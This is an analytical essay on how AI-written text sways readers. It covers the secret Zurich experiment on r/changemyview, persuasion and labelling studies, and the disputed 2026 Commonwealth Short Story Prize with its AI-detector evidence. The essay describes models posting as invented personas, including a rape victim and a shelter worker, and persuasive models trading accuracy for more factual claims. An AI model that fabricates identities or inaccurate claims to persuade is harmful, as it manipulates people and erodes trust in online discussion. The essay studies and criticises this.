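Many of the comments were written as if by an invented person. The moderators' examples include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another, who claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" the harm done by talk of men versus women.

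*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 archived comments. The supposed author claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. These figures are approximate because a language model coded the comments and the researchers checked its identity labels on only 100 cases.

A claim like "I work at a domestic violence shelter" is a cue in the text that also acts as an authorship label, and here the label was false. A reader who gave an argument more weight because of it was influenced by an invented experience. Few people would accept that influence if they knew about it, so it fits the definition of manipulation used here. However, nobody knows how many deltas the comments won because of these invented experiences. The archive doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, and the conditions differed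 in what information the models had about the poster and how they were trained, not in what personal claims the comments could include. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare each comment with a version that made the same argument without the life story.

### What a delta measures

The draft's example of a delta comes from a discussion about paying teachers more in subjects short of staff. One commenter replied that this would breed resentment between departments, and the poster awarded them a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another reader dismissed the same argument as a description of a toxic English teacher. A delta therefore records one person's response, and that person may have adjusted their view without reversing it.

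Awarding a delta is partly a judgement of quality, because a good argument should change more minds than a bad one. But a clumsy comment can win a delta by mentioning one fact the poster didn't know, and posters may not award one to an excellent comment if they have already heard its arguments. Posters may also award deltas to be gracious, on a forum where members are supposed to be open to persuasion. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, though early votes can attract later ones.

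*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) measured onlookers' opinions instead. Three older models replied to r/changemyview posts from before 2016, and crowdworkers compared these replies with human comments that had won deltas. In 83% of cases, the crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title, whereas winning human comments rarely did. The crowdworkers may have been right, but they were predicting someone else's reaction, and only the human comments had changed anyone's mind.

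### How fair the comparison was

The human baseline is the share of all direct replies that won a delta. It includes hasty replies as well as careful ones, while each model-written comment was the judge's top choice out of sixteen. But the baseline also favours humans in one way, because a human reply counted as a success if it led to a delta anywhere in the conversation below it, so people could succeed by continuing to argue. The models' accounts seem to have seldom done this, since the archive has 1,532 comments from 1,515 threads.

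The researchers also compared the models with experienced users, who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and had earned at least 30 deltas before that. The generic replies won deltas at a higher rate than 96.5% of these users. This comparison is better evidence than the headline claim that the models were three to six times as persuasive as humans, because it doesn't depend on careless commenters.

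A more serious weakness is that the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, and people who don't intend to change their minds may be more likely to delete theirs. If the three groups were about the same size, the remaining posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the missing posts had produced any, the models would have won deltas on 6.6% of all the posts, still more than twice the human baseline. Deletions could therefore explain much but not all of the models' advantage.

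Other AI use on the forum could have affected the results in two ways. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out that the comparison depends on nobody else on the forum using AI to improve their arguments. If some people were, the baseline isn't purely human, and unaided people may do even worse than 2.7%. Forum members also asked how the researchers could know that the posters were human, since a delta from a bot doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

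It is hard to tell how common either problem was. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 223,775 comments from 149 communities, but one of its two detectors could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's comments. The study found no sign that machine-written comments had increased faster in communities where people seek information than in others. This comparison between communities doesn't show how many comments on r/changemyview came from models.

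### Consent

The moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. In a note to them, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also pointed out that posters ask for arguments against their own views, and that a person had read every comment before it went up. The Atlantic quotes them as also arguing that "an unaware setting was necessary" to imitate how people would respond to a real, undisclosed campaign.

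The human reviewers approved a long first-person account by a supposed victim of statutory rape, which makes the promise of human review less reassuring. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also reports that the prompt for profiling posters included the false claim that they had given informed consent.

A University of Zurich ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones, without consulting it again. After the moderators complained, the university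 formally warned the lead researcher but defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish.

The researchers were right that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving anyone who hadn't agreed. That method is much more ethical, but it can't earn a delta from the original poster, who never sees the model's reply. This limitation doesn't entitle researchers to deceive people. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its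 purpose if its members suspect they are arguing with bots.

Readers of that article disagreed about whether the deception mattered. One argued that the effect came from the words, whoever wrote them, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. Another replied that they change their mind online only because they sense they are talking to a person, and would stop if AI comments became common.

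### Persuasion by volume

Experiments with consenting participants have shown more clearly why model-written arguments persuade. The largest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the models to use strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or providing facts and evidence.

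Concentrating on facts was the most persuasive strategy. Models that did so moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Personalisation added less than half a point, which is consistent with the tiny difference in the Zurich study.

Arguments that made more factual claims were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

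Training for persuasion had a similar drawback. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose from at least twelve candidates at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the models to imitate successful conversations improved their accuracy but didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The Zurich team also got disappointing results from imitating winning comments, although its replies went through a selection process too.

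In further experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could match the models. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues. AI still moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and coached debaters were just as persuasive as AI.

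Reddit users have hours to write a reply and can make it as long as they like, so a determined person could include as many facts as a model does. But few people will do that for a stranger, while a model can do it in every thread. The archived comments had a median length of 226 words, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of them cited outside sources, such as laws or research.

If a comment changes a reader's mind with relevant facts, that is ordinary persuasion and the comment deserves its delta. This is the most favorable explanation for the models, but readers in the 2026 experiments were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why the number of claims matters: each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits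 the reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only in the third case would the number of claims itself win approval that the argument hasn't earned, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A delta records what a poster thinks at the time, so many of the r/changemyview posters who changed their minds may since have returned to their earlier views.

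### Whether a label would have helped

For factual arguments, telling readers that a model wrote them may not have made much difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. On average, the message raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label had almost no effect compared with no label. It made the message 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label did, but that difference could easily be chance. Among people who believed what they were told, the gap was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, so a small penalty for the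 AI label remains possible.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a newer model in conversation with 1,500 British adults. The model shifted people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. However, nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned nothing new from the plain label. Posters on r/changemyview, by contrast, knew that every direct reply was supposed to challenge their view, but did not know they were reading a model's writing.

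People can think less of a text and still be influenced by it, so these results need not conflict with the label experiments on fiction, in which readers rated stories lower when they were labelled as AI-written. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a warning about the effects of an AI's sycophancy lowered people's opinion of its responses but did little to stop them from following its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. Those people may still have changed their minds after reading the arguments.

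None of these experiments tested invented life stories. A statistic about railways can be true even if a model wrote it, but "I'm a male survivor" is false when a model writes it, and an honest label would reveal that. Gallegos and colleagues expect the penalty for AI authorship to be larger when a message sounds more personal and human. Labelling the Zurich comments as AI-written might therefore have had almost no effect on the factual arguments while making the testimony worthless.

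### Why nobody noticed

The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. One reason is that a typical poster saw only one of them among many other replies. The 33 accounts in the archive posted 1,532 comments in almost as many threads. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens of the comments, knowing that models had written them, and still thought most seemed reasonable and genuine.

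Across the whole archive, the comments look much less natural. Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly all of them claimed authority, such as personal experience or an outside source, whereas most human counter-arguments on the forum claim none. They also found disagreement or correction in 93% of the comments, far more than in human ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier studies, not from the same threads. A single reply that corrects the poster, cites a study and mentions the author's job is normal on a debating forum. It becomes suspicious only when hundreds of replies do the same, and someone would have to know which accounts belonged together to notice that.

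The forum's rules may also have discouraged members from voicing suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment, they assured members they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking Rule 3, which suggests that accusing another user of being a bot normally does break it. Members who suspected a bot may have said nothing or reported it privately, and the researchers wouldn't have known.

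By the time the moderators published their list, Reddit had removed about twenty of the accounts for violating its terms of service, and only thirteen were still active. Its chief legal officer said the company hadn't known about the experiment while it was running, so Reddit may have removed the accounts for something other than what they wrote.

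## The disputed 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Zurich researchers said no Reddit user had raised suspicions about comments that models wrote. In the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, many readers were certain that a model had written stories whose authors say they used no AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated and believes the authors.

### From the citation to the award

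The prize is for unpublished short fiction by writers from Commonwealth countries and pays £2,500 to each of five regional winners and £5,000 to the overall winner. In 2026 a team of readers and then a panel of judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five, according to The Free Press (2026). The literary magazine Granta, which had published the regional winners every year since 2012, put the stories online on 12 May, and the Commonwealth Foundation announced the winners the next day.

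The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. In the story, a poor farmer named Vishnu becomes obsessed with Zoongie, who works in the village rum shop, and plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well. In her citation, included in the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the Caribbean judge Sharma Taylor called Nazir's language "sublime—precise yet richly evocative" and praised "a voice of restraint and quiet authority".

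By 17 May, people on X were doubting the story. In *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, Ilo (2026) describes finding a post that day in which the Nigerian critic Chimezie Chike complained about it. On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi said on X that a ChatGPT-generated story had won a prestigious prize, and pointed to its "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. He later wrote in the New Statesman (2026) that he had been certain within a few sentences because he had read so much AI prose. Others put the story through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged all of it.

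Pangram, the company behind the detector, then checked every regional winner since 2012. It reported flagging three of the five winners from 2026, one of the five from 2025 and none from earlier years (Pangram, 2026). The other two flagged stories from 2026 were "The Bastion's Shadow" by John Edward DeMicoli, from Malta, and "Mehendi Nights" by Sharon Aruparayil, from India. The writers strongly rejected the accusations, and every shortlisted writer had told the Foundation that they used no AI.

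On 19 May the Foundation defended its judging, saying that the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until there was a reliable way to detect AI that also suited unpublished fiction. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, disclosed that the magazine had asked Claude about Nazir's story, and said the stories would stay online until the Foundation reached a conclusion. On 19 June Granta withdrew. In a statement quoted by Scroll.in, it said it would end all external publishing partnerships for the sake of its "editorial integrity".

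Three days later, the Foundation announced that its review had found no use of AI in the winning stories. On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. The novelist Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving".

### What a detector measures

A detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI writing. Some detectors, such as GPTZero, measure how unpredictable the word choices are (perplexity) and how much that varies across the text, on the theory that people's writing is less predictable and more uneven than a model's. Pangram instead learns from labelled examples. The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* explains that these include pairs of texts, such as a magazine's book review and a model's review of the same book in the same style. The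 pairing stops the detector from relying on the topic. The company also looks for human texts that the detector mistakes for AI writing and trains it further on those.

Many people misunderstood Pangram's result for Nazir's story. The detector divides a text into segments and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-written. "100%" therefore meant that it had flagged every segment, not that there was a 100% probability that AI wrote the story. Scroll.in also gives 88% as the result for "Mehendi Nights", but Pangram attributes that figure to a winner from 2025.

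Two independent tests measured how often detectors are wrong about fiction. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000. Epoch AI, a research group, used 165 passages of fiction published before 2022 and 99 imitations of the same authors written by new models.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
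| Human novels wrongly flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Human fiction wrongly flagged (Epoch AI) | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| Imitations missed (Epoch AI) | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |

Pangram's results are impressive, but finding no errors doesn't prove there are none. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.3% of human novels would have a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 excerpts without a mistake. With only 165 passages, a detector with a 1.8% error rate would have the same chance. Jabarian and Imas also chose the threshold that worked best on the texts they were testing, which inflates every detector's measured accuracy. And Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts by the fine-tuned GPT-4o in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, so its "human" verdicts are less trustworthy than its "AI" ones.

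Neither test was designed to measure errors on Caribbean fiction. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) objects that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English, and that nobody asked the earlier winners for permission to test their stories. The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 Stanford study, which found that many detectors misclassified the work of non-native speakers. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award, then came the AI* (2026) notes that this study predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. But an accurate detector can still produce unfair results if people mostly use it on writers from certain countries.

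### Thousands of entries

Suppose the Foundation had screened all 7,806 entries. Let p be the share of entries that models wrote, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human stories that it wrongly flags. The probability that a model wrote a flagged story is

P(model, if flagged) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

The table below uses a made-up value of 1%, or 78 stories, for p. The detector misses one model-written story in 70, according to a test that Pangram's chief executive cited to The Atlantic.

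| Human stories wrongly flagged (f) | Writers falsely accused | Flagged stories that models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7%, Originality.ai's rate in Epoch AI's test | 749 | 9% |
| 0.5%, the strict limit that Jabarian and Imas propose | 39 | 67% |
| 0.01%, the rate that Pangram claims | 0.8 | 99% |

In the second row, the detector is wrong about only one human story in 200, but a third of the accused writers are innocent because human stories far outnumber model-written ones. Screening only the 25 shortlisted stories would lead to far fewer false accusations, about one every eight years at the same error rate.

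This arithmetic doesn't explain the flags on the actual winners, because Pangram flagged three of only five stories, not three of thousands. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of human stories at random, the chance that it would wrongly flag three or more of five is about one in 800,000. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) calls three mistakes implausible and recommends that prizes use the detector.

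But a detector's errors depend on style, and the same panel chose all five stories, perhaps for qualities they share. If Pangram mistakes those qualities for signs of AI writing, its errors would cluster among the winners. The second row of the table includes 39 wrongly flagged human stories, and judges who like that kind of prose could easily have picked three of them.

The clean results for 2012 to 2024 count against this explanation, since earlier judges presumably liked similar writing. They don't rule it out, because fashions change and people may pick up phrases from the AI prose they read. Neither test included dictated prose, though Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Nazir writes by speech-to-text because health conditions prevent him from typing for long. The flags were a good reason to investigate but not enough to establish that anyone had used AI. The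 Authors Guild, the main organisation for published writers in the US, warns against accusing a writer based only on a detector's result.

### Drafts and a chatbot's opinion

According to Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, the Foundation spoke in detail with all the regional winners about how they worked, and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It did not use an AI detector, partly because the writers had not agreed to it. After consulting the judges, the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

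Drafts can contain evidence that a finished story doesn't. Scenes that move, characters that change and clumsy sentences that improve over several weeks suggest that someone composed the story, and they would take real effort to fake. Timestamps alone are weaker evidence, because a person can spend hours copying out or revising someone else's text. Farook's statement doesn't describe what the drafts contained, so outsiders can't tell how convincing they were. The Foundation had an interest in clearing its winners, but it also had good reason not to give its main award to someone it expected critics to expose.

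Dictation complicates this kind of evidence. A dictated paragraph can appear in a document all at once, as a pasted one does, so an investigator who expects to see slow typing might find it suspicious. Recordings or rough notes would be more useful, but an innocent writer may have kept neither.

The Caine Prize for African Writing later faced a similar accusation and described its review in more detail. Simbarashe Kundizeza, from Zimbabwe, won in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story, though it had classified all 25 previous winning stories as human-written. Kundizeza denied using AI. *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* (Fleming, 2026) reports that an independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, and that the prize interviewed him, the judges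 and the magazine that first published the story. NPR reports that the investigators established that he had worked on it for 27 hours. The prize confirmed his award.

That result is easier to trust because the investigator was independent. The 27 hours only measure time spent on a document, though, and are most persuasive alongside the changes he made in that time. The Atlantic has defended its article as in the public interest. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe Pangram.

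Claude's answer to Granta's question was much weaker evidence than the drafts or the detector. Claude replied that Nazir's story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Rausing also quoted its reservation that a few passages, including one about Zoongie's morning greeting and another about an acre of land, were specific in a way that models still struggle to achieve. She added that this kind of AI critique might itself be biased, and that people might never learn the truth.

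A chatbot has been trained on enough AI prose to recognise some of its patterns, so Claude's answer has some value as evidence. But it came with no measured error rate, and a differently worded question might have produced a different answer. Moëll's experiment with R1 suggests that the reasons Claude gave add little.

Some reports made the answer sound more authoritative than it was. Rowe wrote in *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story* that Granta had reviewed the story and reached this conclusion itself. In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan (2026) likewise attributed it to an internal Granta review. Readers of either account could reasonably have thought that experienced editors had studied the story and decided against Nazir.

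### Plot instead of prose

Pangram doesn't give reasons for its verdict on a story that a reader can check. StoryScope, which Russell and colleagues built from their collection of matched human and model-written stories, looks for signs of AI authorship in narrative choices, which readers can examine for themselves.

A model compared 600 of the stories and generated questions about how they differed, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. The researchers removed duplicates, leaving 304 questions, and another model answered them for all 61,608 stories. They then set aside 47 questions that depended on prose style and trained a classifier on the answers to the other 257.

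| Narrative choice | Human stories | Model-written stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Story is ambivalent about the protagonist's choices | 59% | 38% |

The classifier scored 93.2% on a measure called macro-F1. For human stories, precision is the share of stories labelled human that really are, and recall is the share of human stories that get that label. The two combine as

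F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent one for model-written stories. Several classifiers that worked from the full text scored over 99%, so StoryScope isn't the most accurate method. Its advantage is that its signs are harder to edit out. When a model rewrote the clichés and purple prose in 278 of Gemini's stories, StoryScope's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

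Any one of these signs is weak evidence about a single story. If a person and a model are equally likely to have written a story, noticing that the narrator explains the theme raises the probability that a model wrote it only to 77/(77 + 52), or about 60%. The whole classifier does much better, but its published scores imply that it mistook roughly 11% of the human stories for model-written ones. If people had written every entry for the Commonwealth prize, that error rate would have meant more than 800 false accusations.

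StoryScope might do worse on real entries. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* lists Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates among the study's human writers. A beginner who sticks to one plot and spells out the moral would look more like a model on at least two of the measures in the table. StoryScope is also not fully independent of Pangram. Jenna Russell, the study's lead author, interned at the company and took part in its analysis of the Commonwealth winners, and Pangram helped pay for the study's use of models.

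Explaining the theme is also one of the habits Weisberg noticed in the ChatGPT stories that readers preferred. If it helped those stories, it can raise readers' opinion of a story while making a detector like StoryScope more likely to flag it. A human writer who states the theme to please a judge would also risk being flagged.

### Sunrise over a sink

Taylor praised Nazir's "vivid, lush imagery". Marlon James, a Booker Prize-winning Jamaican novelist, told people to forget AI for a second and consider that a story with the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink" had won an international competition. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* calls the same line completely incomprehensible.

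The comparison with the sink could suggest light reaching a plain room before the day's work begins, since sinks often stand under windows. KBC also lists "her laugh is bright as zinc" among the lines readers found vague, but zinc-coated roofs are common in the Caribbean and glare in the sun. UnHerd (2026) picks out "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men" as bizarre. A generous reader might picture men who have sat still so long that they seem part of the furniture, until Zoongie walks past. These readings take some effort, and a sceptic could fairly say that the reader is doing the writer's work. People make that effort more willingly for an author they trust.

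The Argument makes a more careful criticism by comparing the flagged stories with the others. In "Me and Ma'am", Lisa-Anne Julien's winning story for Africa, a domestic worker says that the word "just" in her employer's mouth feels like the cotton balls she stuffs into a jar in the bathroom. The comparison gives readers a sense of her job as well as the word. The Argument finds that the similes in the flagged stories have no such connection to the narrator or to what follows. Whether that criticism is fair doesn't depend on who wrote the stories. But the critic chose the examples knowing which three stories Pangram had flagged, and may have looked harder for faults in them. As a check, someone who doesn't know which stories were flagged could sort the similes again.

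RealClearBooks' *Did AI Write a Prize-Winning Story?* (2026) cites "maybe rain took a shape and decided to keep it", a line about Zoongie's name, as an example of the story's "glitchy metaphors". Yet Claude classed the passage about her morning greeting as among the most human parts of the story. Even the people and programs that flagged the story as possibly AI-written disagreed about whether everything about Zoongie sounded artificial.

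None of this shows a particular reader changing their mind. Taylor and James are two different readers, and James might have disliked the line in any year. Doughty's praise in June suggests that the accusations didn't change the judges' opinion, though the judges would have found it awkward to admit it if they had. The suspicion most clearly affected which sentences people saw. Readers who came to the story through the accusation first saw a few of its strangest lines, out of context and presented as evidence.

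The judges may also have been generous to the story because of where its author came from. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, argues that literary institutions excuse incoherence as authenticity when the writing comes from certain parts of the world. She compares Nazir's story with the work of the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, whom the publisher Faber celebrated in the 1950s partly for his irregular English. If she is right, describing the author as "a writer from rural Trinidad" can raise readers' opinion of a story, just as the label "AI" can lower it. Several of the judges come from the regions they judged, but Abushouk thinks they could have absorbed the same expectations.

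If the Foundation's conclusion is correct, a human writer won a prize and then suffered much the same penalty that false AI labels produce in experiments. His story would then be evidence of prejudice against supposed AI writing, and would have no bearing on whether models can win undeserved praise. People who reject the Foundation's conclusion treat Taylor's citation as proof that model-written prose can impress expert judges. Outsiders haven't seen the drafts that might show whether a model wrote the story. Even knowing for certain who wrote it wouldn't explain why the judges liked it, because nobody asked them to judge a version without the similes.

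## How to measure a text's influence on its readers' judgement

Suppose someone had given the Commonwealth judges a copy of Nazir's story without its similes, and they had liked it less. Critics could have said that the similes had impressed the judges more than they should have, and admirers could have said that the similes were good. A text's influence on a quality judgement is the gap between the rating a reader gave, J, and the rating that the text's merits warranted, W:

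influence = J − W

Wen and colleagues knew both numbers, because their questions had right answers. For fiction, nobody can observe W.

Researchers can still measure changes in influence if they keep W fixed. When two groups read the same words under different conditions, W is the same for both and cancels out:

(J₁ − W) − (J₂ − W) = J₁ − J₂

Any difference between the groups' ratings then comes from influence or chance. If the words differ as well, the difference in influence is (J₁ − J₂) − (W₁ − W₂), and W₁ − W₂ is unknown.

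### Crossing the text, the label and the cue

A good experiment would start with stories by models and by people. The researchers would make a second version of each story that leaves out a suspected cue, such as the sentence that states the theme. Human writers state their themes too, so the researchers could choose human stories that contain such a sentence. They would tell half the readers of each version that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did, as in Sears and Weisberg's study. Each reader would give a score out of ten to one version of one story, so that nobody could compare versions and guess the experiment's purpose.

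These ratings are invented:

| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human story, cue cut | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Human story, cue kept | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Model story, cue cut | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Model story, cue kept | 6.7 | 6.3 |

A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across all the other factors. In this table, the human label, the model's text and the cue each raise the average from 6.0 to 6.3, but these effects mean different things.

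The label's effect is the easiest to interpret because both columns contain the same stories. Unless authorship is itself a merit, W is the same in both columns and the whole 0.3 is influence. The text's effect shows only that readers preferred these model-written stories, which may be better or may just seem better. The cue's effect is ambiguous in the same way, although two versions of a story differ much less than two different stories do.

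An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on another factor. Here the cue adds an average of 0.4 points to the model's stories and 0.2 to the human ones. The model's stories therefore lead by 0.4 points with the cue and 0.2 without it, so half of the 0.4-point lead depends on the cue. The cue might add more to the model's stories because training taught the model to use it well, or because those stories have fewer other qualities that readers like.

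The cue also adds 0.4 when readers think a person wrote the story, but only 0.2 when they think an AI did. Readers may find a stated theme less wise and more formulaic when they think it came from a machine. *How literary can literariness be?* (2016) describes two related experiments on whether people process figures of speech such as oxymorons differently when they believe a text is literary.

The invented ratings contain no interaction between text and label, since the human label raises ratings equally for both kinds of story. Real readers' ratings can contain one. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 68 business students rated film synopses of about 80 words. Revealing that an AI had written a synopsis lowered its ratings, but falsely attributing human synopses to an AI raised theirs. The students may have expected little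 of an AI and been pleasantly surprised. The experiment used only three conditions: no labels, true labels, and an AI label on everything. None of the model's synopses carried a human label, so the table can't be completed from these results.

### Cutting a cue changes the story

In "Fifty Minutes", cutting the narrator's praise for Jessica's sentence would also shorten the scene and remove a joke and part of the narrator's character. Readers might like the scene less for any of these reasons.

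*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a certain feature from the effect of the feature itself. Researchers can measure the effect of the documents by randomly assigning them to readers and comparing the responses. The effect of the feature is harder to measure because researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains.

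Even a tiny edit can change more than the feature being tested. *Parallelisms and deviations* used proverbs in their original form and in versions without rhyme, without metre, or without either. The altered proverbs were typically one or two words longer, which made them less succinct and memorable but easier to understand. A reader who prefers the original might like its rhyme or just its brevity.

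Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, tried to correct for such side effects statistically. They had language models write comments while they turned one feature up or down inside the model, which they acknowledge is rarely "surgical". They then adjusted for everything else in the text, using a numerical summary from which they had removed the information about the feature. If a detailed summary still contains the feature, adjusting for it leaves nothing to compare, and a crude summary misses some of the side effects. In simulations, their method gave consistently better estimates than using the full summary.

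A method like this could deal with accidental changes in length or rhythm, but it can't show whether the cue itself makes the text better. If the narrator's compliment raises ratings by 0.3, its undue influence is zero if it also makes the story 0.3 better and 0.4 if it makes the story 0.1 worse, yet the ratings are the same in both cases.

Researchers could partly avoid this problem by asking readers to rate Jessica's sentence instead of the story. The sentence is the same in both versions, so if readers admire it more when the narrator has just called it perfect, the compliment has probably influenced them. This seems to me the cleanest comparison available, though someone could object that a line's merit depends on its scene.

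Researchers could also test the compliment on a dull sentence, but "Fifty Minutes" is a satire, so readers might enjoy the mismatch as a joke about the narrator.

A more drastic approach is to remove the meaning and keep the cue. *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry* compared how much listeners liked versions of 60 German stanzas with and without rhyme and metre, in real words and in invented ones. If rhyme makes people like a stanza of invented words more, the reason can't be that it improves what the stanza says. But sound is one of a poem's merits, so this would not prove that rhyme makes people overrate a poem.

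### Giving readers a second chance

Researchers can also ask readers to judge the same story again after a second reading. Kuijpers and Hakemulder, in *Understanding and Appreciating Literary Texts Through Rereading*, cite earlier findings that people appreciate literary narratives more on a second reading, but not when the literary features have been removed. A story that impresses people the first time and disappoints them the second may therefore have relied on surface effects. But Kuijpers and Hakemulder also consider a simpler explanation for the increase in appreciation, which is that people feel they understand the text better. Any surface effect that swayed readers the first time is also still in the text and may sway them again.

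If readers rate the story from memory after a delay, the cue's effect may fade, but they may also forget what was good about the story. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of AI's persuasive effect had disappeared within months, and the effect of accurate arguments can fade as easily as that of bad ones.

Close-reading questions, such as what the ending of Mr. Penrose's story revealed, are better suited to testing a specific suspicion. But they also influence what readers value, and a quiz about plot would be unfair to a story that depends on mood. Every story should get the same questions, and they should come from someone who doesn't know which stories a model wrote.

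Researchers can tell readers about the cue to test whether they accept its influence, which matters for deciding whether it is manipulation. If readers lower their ratings after learning that a narrator's praise can make a line seem better, they may now think the line didn't deserve the higher rating. They may also be overreacting to a hint that someone has tricked them. To check, researchers could warn another group about a harmless feature, such as the characters' names. If ratings fell just as far, suspicion would explain the drop. Unchanged ratings wouldn't prove that readers accept the influence, because a warning may not remove it. A warning about sycophantic AI, for example, did little to stop people from following its advice.

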